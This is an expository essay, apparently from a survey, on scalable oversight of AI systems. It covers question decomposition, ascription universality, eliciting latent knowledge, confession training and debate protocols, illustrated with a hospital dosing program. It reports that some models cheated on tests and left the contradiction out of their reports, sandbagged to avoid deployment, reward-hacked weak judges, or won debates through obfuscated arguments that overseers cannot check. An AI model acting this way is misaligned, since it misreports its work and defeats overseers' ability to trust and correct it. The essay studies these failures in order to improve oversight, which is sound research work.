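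The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues picked difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The human rubrics also took a lot of work, since two annotators wrote each one independently and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Even so, this result is the most direct evidence here that the choice of questions can limit a model's judgement.

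Smaller studies also found that the questions matter, but one suggests that people don't always write the best ones. *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025) used one small model for answering and varied the size of the model that wrote the subquestions. Accuracy was 49.2% with the smallest question-writer and 54.9% with the largest. *One More Question is Enough* (2025) tested quantitative questions in specialised fields. A model trained to write subquestions led to more accurate answers than a model prompted with the researchers' hand-designed examples. The researchers suggest this is because people may not know which reasoning steps a language model most needs.

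Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, instead kept the questions fixed. They checked every decomposition by hand, so any error had to come from the answering. On one of their six datasets, following the verified subquestions raised the accuracy of Qwen 72B, a mid-sized model, by 26.8 points. GPT-5.1 gained at most 3.2 points on any dataset and lost up to 7.8 points when it answered the subquestions one at a time. They tested only answers, and their results suggest that strong models gain little from a good list of questions when they can work out the steps themselves.

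The wording of most of these questions shows how to break them into subquestions. To find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, you need the founding members, their capitals and the most northerly of those. Madhwal and colleagues report that a mid-sized model could usually produce a usable list of subquestions for questions like this. The wording of "Should we adopt this program?" doesn't show what the subquestions are, or that children matter.

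A longer list of questions is not necessarily more complete. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a model that could write up to five subquestions to help it search for documents. On one dataset it wrote exactly five in 98.6% of cases, although about two-thirds of the questions needed only two pieces of evidence. The number of subquestions had almost no correlation with the amount of evidence needed. The medical director should therefore draw no conclusion from the fact that her overseer asked five questions.

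Naming the right topic also doesn't guarantee a useful question. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares several ways of having models write rubrics for financial research. One method named more of the experts' criteria than *FinAutoRubric*'s own method did, but on all three benchmarks its scores agreed least with the experts' scores. The rival methods often named a criterion without giving the value a correct answer should contain. A hospital rubric with the line "check children's doses" would have a similar weakness if it didn't give the correct doses.

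Like the relay, tests that score only the final result do not separate bad questions from bad answers. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), small models chose their own subgoals for 200 programming tasks and then wrote code for each subgoal. Splitting the tasks raised one model's successes from 5 to 15, but no model solved more than 10% of the tasks. These counts do not show how many failures came from bad subgoals and how many came from bad code.

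Some researchers still have people check the lists they need to depend on. For *How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares models with human experts in mathematical modelling contests, a model drafted the subtasks for each problem. Experts then checked whether the subtasks captured all the requirements in the problem description, and the team revised the list until they did. The experts had a text to check the list against because contest organisers write down what a solution must cover, but the medical director has no such text.

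## An overseer that knows everything the system knows

A gap in the overseer's questions might do no harm if the overseer already knew everything the system under review knows. Paul Christiano proposed a standard of this kind in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He asked whether large enough teams of people, organised as in iterated amplification or debate, could match any reasoning that works.

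The practical problem behind the proposal is informed oversight, which means judging a system's work while knowing at least as much as the system does. An overseer can be cleverer than a system and still not know something the system knows. In Christiano's example, a system asked to write original literature copies from a single book. The overseer can't search every book, so it may reward the result as original.

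The hospital's dosing program could contain a fact of this kind. Suppose it predicts the level of the drug in each patient's blood before recommending a dose, and correctly predicts dangerously high levels in children. It recommends those doses anyway because its designers set the safety limit for adults. The screen shows only the dose, not the predicted level that would change the verdict.

### Finding out what each side believes

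Christiano calls the overseer A and the system C. To find out what A believes, you ask it. If you ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes and A answers "probably", you take A to believe that there probably are. Christiano points out that this method would fail for someone who speaks only Spanish or answers dishonestly.

C may be any computation, including one that doesn't answer questions, so he allows several methods of ascribing beliefs to it:

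- Put questions to C in some suitable code and treat its outputs as answers.
- Assume that C is pursuing a goal and work out which beliefs would make its choices sensible. A chess program's moves might show that it expects black to win from a certain position.
- Examine how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, you can say that C "knows" it is prime.

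An engineer could apply the last method to the dosing program. If a number in its memory rises and falls with the drug level in children's blood, the program counts as knowing that level.

Christiano does not think there is one right answer to what a system believes, so A has to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. A method is reasonable if it doesn't work out the answers itself. For example, a program that prints "safe" next to every dose does not know which doses are safe, because a method would have to check the doses itself to ascribe that knowledge to the program. Christiano has no precise rule for what counts as reasonable and calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

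### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No overseer could meet a definition of "better informed" that required a more accurate estimate of every quantity, because learning more can make an individual estimate less accurate. Suppose two doctors both think a child has a 10% chance of a bad reaction. One then learns that the child has kidney disease and raises her estimate to 30%. If the child has no reaction, her estimate was further from the truth than the other doctor's, although she knew more.

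Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the viewpoint of a third party. From that viewpoint, one set of beliefs dominates another if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In the hospital's case, the symbols have these meanings:

- **𝔼** gives the medical director's own expectations, and the vertical bar means "given that she has learned".
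- **𝔼¹** is the overseer's set of beliefs, which you can picture as an endless table with an estimate for every quantity.
- **𝔼²** is the same kind of table for the beliefs ascribed to the dosing program.
- **X** is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as how many of the next 1,000 children will get an unsafe dose.
- **𝔼¹[X]** is the overseer's estimate of X.
- **Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)** is a piece of information about the two tables, for example that the overseer's estimate of X is about 5 and the program's is about 300. "Nice" roughly means that the property is simple and that, when it is true, a limited number of approximate entries from the tables are enough to establish it.

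The left side is the director's best guess at X given this information, and the right side is her best guess at the overseer's estimate given the same information. If the two are always equal, she trusts the overseer no matter what she learns about its beliefs and the program's.

Suppose the reviewer learns that the overseer predicts 5 unsafe doses, while the program's internal predictions imply 300. If the overseer dominates the program from her viewpoint, she still expects about 5. If the program's figure would raise her estimate to 200, the overseer does not dominate, because she thinks the program's predictions reflect information that the overseer lacks.

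No single overseer can dominate every computation, because a more sophisticated computation is always possible. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, written A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. In an idealised version, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, while in a practical version it can also use C as a hint, for example by inspecting its internal workings. Christiano would like A[C] to need only slightly more power than C.

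An overseer that met this standard would solve the informed oversight problem in a simple setting. Suppose a system chooses between two designs, the overseer rewards each design according to how good it expects that design to be, and the system always picks the design with the higher reward. Anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs over the system's must then expect the chosen design to be the better one.

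The standard is hard to meet because useful knowledge inside a system may have no label. Christiano describes a stock-market forecaster that fills in a large table of numbers, where each row corresponds to an unnamed fact about the world. To know what the forecaster knows, an overseer would have to search for the pairing of rows with facts that best explains why the forecasts succeed. In the hospital's case, it would have to discover that a certain number in the program's memory is a child's blood level. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than the search that produced the forecaster, but he doubts that any of his practical designs would be universal without further mechanisms.

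### Whether the standard makes missing questions harmless

The equation has to hold for every X, and one possible X is the number of patients the program will harm in its first year. If the overseer dominates the program, the overseer's estimate of this number already reflects everything the program knows about children. In principle, the medical director could ask the overseer for this number and ignore the list of five questions.

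But an overseer that works by subquestions has to estimate harm from their answers. If no subquestion concerns children, the estimate leaves children out and the overseer does not dominate the program. To show that the overseer meets the standard, someone would have to show that its subquestions cover everything relevant that the program knows, and the director could not check that coverage.

An overseer could also know about the children's doses without anyone asking. Christiano's method infers A's beliefs from the answers A would give, but the definition doesn't determine which questions people actually ask. The model that supplies the hospital's five answers might have correctly answered "300 in 1,000" if asked about children, but that knowledge wouldn't affect the result of a rule that uses only those five answers.

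The standard also depends on who applies it, as Christiano admits. In his example, a debate he judges may be universal from his viewpoint, but one that Alice judges cannot be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. A medical director who has worked only on adult wards might trust the overseer's figure of 5 whatever she heard about the program. A children's pharmacist might side with the program as soon as he heard its figure of 300. The same overseer would then fail the standard for him but meet it for her, partly because she knows so little about children's doses.

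Christiano accepts a subjective standard because people's worries about AI rest on arguments that something bad will happen. A technique that answers those arguments removes the reason for worrying, even though bad things may still happen. His standard also requires the director's trust to hold whatever she might learn about the program's beliefs, which is stricter than requiring that she see no problem. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, which would not depend on a viewpoint, but philosophers have long worked on that problem without making enough progress for his purposes.

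No observation can confirm that an overseer meets the standard. The equation covers infinitely many quantities, and it concerns what the director would expect after hearing facts that nobody may ever tell her. One counterexample, such as an engineer finding the 300 inside the program, would show that the overseer fails.

### Objections in the comments

One commenter asked about a quantity that only the person applying the standard knows, such as a random number she has just thought of. The overseer cannot know it, so the equation fails for a trivial reason. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which the overseer's estimate only has to contain everything useful that she could learn from the two sets of beliefs:

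𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Christiano agreed that the original requirement was too strict but showed that this version doesn't remove it. His counterexample is abstract, but it applies to the hospital. Suppose the program gives 2 unsafe doses per 1,000 patients in hospitals without children and 30 per 1,000 in hospitals with them. The overseer knows both figures but not which kind of hospital this is, so it estimates 16. The medical director knows that her hospital treats children, so once she hears the two figures, she expects 30. She could not have worked that out from the 16 alone. The overseer's estimate is wrong even though it knows everything about the program, because it didn't ask who the patients are.

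Christiano expected that the people inside HCH might have to work with small inputs, to protect them from manipulation, and that researchers would then have to judge universality from a similarly limited viewpoint. A commenter objected that it is sensible not to trust a viewpoint that knows less than you do. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy if he convinced you that, with little knowledge of chemistry, you would expect good results from an AI. The AI might cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but overall you should not expect a safety problem. He added that needing such an argument at all probably meant the definition was flawed.

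His reply is reasonable if you have no particular reason to suspect a problem in chemistry. It is less reassuring for the medical director. She and her overseer both learned from adult cases, so the overseer may be weak in the same subject she is.

Christiano also described how C might trick A. C might propose a computer design with a hidden way in for attackers, or one that exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain kinds of consequences. If the trick would work, A[C] would know about it. This covers omissions that a system deliberately exploits, which are probably the most dangerous kind. He conceded that C will sometimes succeed by luck, when it makes an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be right.

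A commenter also objected that nobody can work out a system's beliefs from its outputs alone. The commenter had argued the same about preferences, and concluded that we prescribe a system's beliefs when we interpret it. Answering a related question, Christiano said he did not assume that there was any fact about what a system believes. A has to compete with every reasonable interpretation, but the arbitrary ones add no difficulty, because the only beliefs that are hard to match are those that C has made accurate by doing real work. This answers the objection in theory, but an engineer reviewing the dosing program still has to choose an interpretation.

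### Eliciting latent knowledge

The medical director would not need an all-knowing overseer if she could get the program to report what it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why an honest answer is hard to get. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to follow. A model predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences may tamper with the camera. The model must have latent knowledge of the tampering, meaning that it represents the tampering somewhere inside, because otherwise it could not predict the video correctly.

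The report adds a second component, called the reporter, which has access to the model's internal picture and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the model's picture into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two agree on every training case that people label correctly, but on mislabeled cases the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. When a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

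The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe an attempt to favour the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

People also have to supply the questions. In the report's outline of the training code, a human carries out the function "pose_question" and should choose a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. A direct translator connected to the dosing program would truthfully report that children's blood levels were too high, but only if someone asked about them.

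A broad question can make up for many specific ones that nobody thought to ask. The human evaluators can ask whether the camera shows what is really happening, which covers every kind of tampering, including kinds they have never imagined. The medical director could ask whether every patient will get a safe dose, which is probably the best way for her to use an honest reporter. But that question still reflects what she already cares about, and the answer would not reveal that the supplier plans to stop maintaining the program next year.

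Christiano, Cotra and Xu also suggest training an AI critic to point out ways a person's answer might be wrong. They want the critic to keep mistakes out of the training data, but it would also volunteer facts that nobody had asked for. They expect such criticism to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach to latent knowledge by training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that at deployment the model will draw on its own idea of an ideal evaluator. If that worked, the model might supply considerations that the actual evaluator had missed.

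### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to make a model report its own faults. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when a system message requests one. In the confession, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more reward if it admits to it.

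Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect the model to be honest when it confesses. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Training for the highest reward then favours the trick. Describing the trick afterwards is easy, and so is checking the description. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average than trying to trick the grader again.

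In one experiment, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong, and the grader, a weaker model that was also bad at counting, often accepted these labels. The model's confession reported that the answer had not followed the instruction. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting bad answers, but it was still enough to train confessions that reported nearly all violations.

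Across OpenAI's tests, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all cases rather than of violations. If the model had broken instructions in half the cases, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI found that almost all the unconfessed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake.

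A later training run made confessions more explicit in most tests, but apparently less explicit in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In that test, the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions Barak and colleagues read, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to stay under the limit.

In a confession, the model first lists what its answer should have achieved. This brings back the coverage problem, because the list may leave out unstated requirements, as the models' rubrics did in *RubricBench*. OpenAI's reward model scores the list for completeness, but to do that it must be able to identify what belongs there. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess to questions they ask but "not to questions we did not know to ask for". They think a model's step-by-step reasoning may be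 better at revealing such matters, because it doesn't have to follow a fixed format.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes when asked. They used 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model long tasks with secret instructions, such as organising a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The instructions also told it to keep the secret.

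When the researchers asked directly about a hidden objective, the trained model nearly always admitted having one. Its F1 score, which measures both how many hidden objectives the questioning found and how well it avoided false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. The untrained model always denied having one and scored 0. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the results still depended on the wording and order of the questions. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because booking needlessly expensive flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful. The model also gave more denials when the researchers left out an opening multiple-choice question.

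Training a model to confess might also change how it does its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in a separate set of weights, which is switched off while the model answers.

### What models disclose without a request

The medical director needs the system to mention a problem that nobody has asked about. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether models would do this, using coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no program could satisfy both. A model could cheat by making the tests pass anyway or report the contradiction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. The other three models in the main study cheated 264 times and clearly explained the contradiction to the user in 72 of those cases, or 27%. A cheating model can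 truthfully write that all tests pass and still deceive the user by leaving out the contradiction.

Even models trained in the same way can differ greatly in how often they admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. They started every run from a version that already tended to admit failure, and rewarded only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Tiny rounding differences in the computation were enough to produce very different rates.

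The result suggests that a reviewer shouldn't expect a system to volunteer problems merely because an earlier version did. It doesn't show that OpenAI's confessions are equally unstable, because the models tested were mostly small and their training didn't reward admitting failure. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by discouraging the model from drifting away from its original behaviour when it failed, although this made their smallest models worse at the puzzles.

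They also point out that a model may stay silent about an error because it did not recognise it, or because it recognised it and chose to say nothing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to take a lack of self-knowledge seriously. It found that a model's description of itself fitted other models about as well as it fitted that model. The descriptions were consistent from one occasion to the next, so a reviewer could easily mistake them for real self-knowledge.

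### Faults that the system does not know about

In the example so far, the dosing program correctly predicts children's blood levels. Suppose instead that its predictions for children are wrong, because the trial enrolled only adults and the program treats a child as a small adult. It now predicts a safe level for every child. Even a perfectly honest reporter would say that the doses are safe, and an honest confession would contain no admission. An overseer that knew everything the program knows would make the same mistake, unless it also knew something about children from another source.

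The program could also have the relevant facts without having combined them. One document in its files might show that the trial enrolled only adults, and another that the hospital has a children's ward. Christiano's overseer would have to understand both facts and might well conclude that the trial didn't cover all the hospital's patients. A confessing model would report this problem only if something led it to connect the two facts.

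The earlier formula shows how much disclosure could help. Let u again be the chance that no question covers a serious fault. Let k be the share of these uncovered faults that the system knows about, and let d be the share of those that it discloses. If the reviewer acts on every disclosure, the chance that an uncovered fault escapes notice falls from u to

u(1 − kd)

Suppose that u is 0.2 and the system knows about 60% of the uncovered faults. If it discloses 90% of the faults it knows about, the chance falls to 0.092. If it discloses only 27%, the chance is 0.168. Even if it discloses all of them, the chance is 0.08, because it can't disclose the 40% it doesn't know about.

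Researchers can estimate d from experiments with confessions, because they choose tasks in which they can recognise the misbehaviour themselves. The medical director can't use those experiments to estimate k for a new dosing program, because she would need to know about faults that neither the program nor her overseer has found.

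## Debate, where an opponent is rewarded for naming an omission

A confession relies on the system under review to report its own faults. In a debate, an opponent has that job and wins by persuading the judge to reject the system's answer. The overseer doesn't have to think of asking about children's doses if the opponent brings them up.

### From the holiday to the hospital

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice argues that the judge should vacation in Alaska, and Bob argues for Bali. The judge may at first think Bali is obviously better because she has forgotten about her passport. An overseer would have to ask about passports to discover the problem, but Alice raises it unasked because Alaska would otherwise lose. The judge may then feel just as sure of Alaska, until Bob mentions the expedited passport service. Because she can be sure and wrong at each stage, the debate ends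 when one debater expects no further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

Suppose the medical director judges a debate about the dosing program. Alice argues for adoption and cites the five satisfactory answers. Bob objects that the trial enrolled only adults and that the hospital has a children's ward. Alice replies that the program adjusts every dose for body weight. Bob points to the page of the software documents showing that the program only scales down the adult dose, and adds that newborns clear this drug more slowly than their weight suggests. The director can read the page and ask a pharmacist about newborns. Alice has no answer, so Bob wins. If Alice could have shown that the hospital's ordering software blocks the program on the children's ward, Bob's objection would have failed because the review would not have needed a question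 about children's doses.

In the shortest kind of debate, Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply. Irving and colleagues write the condition for Alice to win as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is the question, x is Alice's case, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict. The condition is that there is a case for adoption that the judge would still accept after any possible reply. Those replies include pointing out any omission that would change her mind, so the condition comes close to a definition of full coverage, although a real Bob makes only the replies he can find. Irving and colleagues also prove that, if the debaters played perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, because no trained model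 plays perfectly.

Debate at least gives the opponent a reason to look for omissions, which matters for Shah's distinction between a good decomposition existing and someone finding it. In amplification, the module that writes subquestions learns by imitating people. The opponent in a debate is trained to win, so it could come up with objections that no person would have thought of. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that amplification would gain the same advantage if the module that writes subquestions also trained against the module that answers them.

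In a simple test of debate, the debaters chose what the judge saw. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Both debaters could see the whole image, so the honest one always had the decisive evidence.

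### What the opponent must know, gain and show

Bob can name an omission only if he knows about it. Irving and colleagues suggest using one model for both sides, so that neither is stronger, and letting each side read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. If Alice's calculations predicted dangerous drug levels in children, Bob could find that prediction. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

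Bob must also gain by speaking up. One debater's win is the other's loss, which normally gives Bob a reason to mention anything that hurts Alice's case. But some omitted facts would hurt both cases equally. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two dosing programs, neither of which has been tested on children. If Alice defends one and Bob defends the other, neither gains by mentioning the lack of testing. The 2018 rules let Bob answer "neither program" at the start, but he would lose if he switched to that answer after choosing a program, just as Alice would lose the holiday debate if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii. The director could avoid this problem by holding a separate debate about each program, with an opponent who has no program of his own to defend.

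Bob also needs only one fault to win. If he wins by pointing out the children's doses, he may never mention that the program is also dangerous for patients with kidney disease. The director would learn that the program isn't ready, but she would need another debate after the supplier fixed those doses.

Finally, Bob has to make the judge see why the omission matters. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who have shown that they judge well. The judge also needs some way to check the facts, since a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can show her the coin.

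In the earlier formula u(1 − kd), k is the share of uncovered faults that the system knows about, and d here is the share of those known faults that Bob raises successfully. If Bob is a copy of the system, he knows about the same faults. If he raises 95% of them and the judge accepts 80% of his objections, d is 0.76. With u at 0.2 and k at 0.6, the chance that an uncovered fault escapes notice falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. Better incentives can raise d, but they don't change k unless Bob learns something new while preparing his attack.

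### Human debates about physics

*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems, in which one side argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Judges recruited online made poor decisions at first, partly because some were inattentive. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition ensured that judges could not simply solve the debate problems themselves. Someone who did not see the debate explained ambiguous wording in the problems.

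Barnes and Christiano changed the debate rules to counter several tactics that dishonest debaters found. One tactic was to make only true claims that together gave a misleading impression. The rules then required the honest debater to challenge one claim, which didn't help when every claim was true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. An honest debater can argue about this question instead of any single claim.

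This rule is the part of their work most relevant to omissions. In the hospital's case, Bob could accept all five answers and argue that they don't justify adoption because none of them concerns children. The second expert in Ought's film-review experiment could not make this kind of argument, because he or she was limited to quotations.

Another tactic was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later arguments. With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

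Suppose Alice says that the program doses patients accurately. Bob asks the saved copy whether "patients" includes children. If the copy says yes, Bob can use the trial records to attack the claim. If it says no, he can quote the answer to show that Alice's case leaves out children. But he has to think of children before he can ask.

### A false step that nobody can find

The new rules did not stop dishonest debaters from making obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has a fatal error somewhere in its steps that an honest opponent cannot find, even when they know the conclusion is false.

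Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number has prime factors other than itself, using a test that doesn't reveal them, but finding those factors is far beyond any known practical method.

The dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because doing so reliably would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 ranges, and the dishonest debater claims that each contains no factor. The number has only two prime factors, so at most two of these claims are false. An opponent who challenges one range at random has at most a 0.2% chance of picking a false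 claim.

The honest debater also has an argument with several steps, a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can say that one of those steps must be wrong without saying which. Both sides now seem to the judge to be in the same position, because each has given a long argument that the other insists contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. Honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart in their physics debates. Some honest arguments had about 30 statements when less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater.

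Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending an answer. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each part in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can essentially support only conclusions they could have checked in full.

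The same fault affects iterated amplification. According to a reply in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, an overseer may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. If the overseer asked separately whether each of 1,024 ranges contained a factor, the model could reasonably say "almost certainly not" every time, and the overseer would combine these answers into a false conclusion. A reviewer can't reliably distinguish this tree of subquestions from a sound one without working through all of it.

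In all these cases the argument contains a false step, which the opponent could challenge if he knew where it was. An opponent who names a missing question has already found the fault. But obfuscation can still help Alice afterwards. Once Bob asks about children, Alice might answer with a 500-step argument that their doses are safe, and Bob might be unable to find the step that fails.

### Prover-estimator debate

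Researchers have since tried to prevent obfuscation by changing the rules. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that the debater with the correct answer can expect to score higher even with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

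Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid writing everything out by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits up the problem. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find a false step and only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that the answer is yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for yes.
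2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
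5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two sides repeat the process for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and say that they are certainly not all true. This is consistent with his view that Alice's conclusion is wrong, so she gains nothing from the comparison. The subclaim she picks next is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides an error among ten more subclaims in the same way, he will be off by about one point. Bob no longer has to find the error to win, because the new rules require Alice to find a mistake in his estimates instead.

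The theorem compares what Alice earns by telling the truth with what she earns by lying. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, on nearly all questions. The number of rounds is set by d, while ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Against any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob with

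Alice's average reward ≤ P(Alice's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. An Alice who is usually wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not hopelessly more if each split is small. The cost includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. For five subclaims that factor is 32,768, and for ten it is about a billion.

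Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps can be much less stable. Each step might have only a 1% chance of being wrong even though one of them is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

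This difference matters in practice because training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. When d is 4, that is about 256 debates if ρ is 4 and 100 million if ρ is 100.

### How much the theorem settles

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error. The revised version of July 2026 also explains that the protocol will reject some correct answers. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true claim are unstable, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false arguments of the same kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety.

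Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many honest ones too. She didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples. Another researcher replied that the result should still matter to most people who knew of the problem, because it shows that an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power.

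Each is right about a different use of debate. If the hospital's main aim is to keep out dangerous programs, it can accept rejecting a few good ones. But if nearly every argument for a complex program is unstable, the hospital will reject nearly every complex program, and the debates will be of little use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often real questions have stable arguments.

Alice and Bob dispute subclaims that Alice has stated. Bob estimates the probability that each is true, and he cannot add one about children. The theorem assumes that a rule for combining the answers to these subclaims exists in advance and gives the right result whenever the answers are right. The hospital's rule fails this condition if the program gets children's doses wrong, so the theorem would not apply. If the hospital used the rule anyway, Alice could answer all five questions truthfully, Bob could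 give accurate probabilities, and the debate would still end in favour of adoption.

### Debates between language models

Recent experiments have mostly used mathematics, programming and puzzles, because researchers can check the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and supplied the reward. In one arrangement the judge read only the solution, and in the other it also read a critique by the same model that had written the solution. The critic received a higher reward when the solution received a lower one.

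Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain at the peak is small, but the later stability matters more in practice because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

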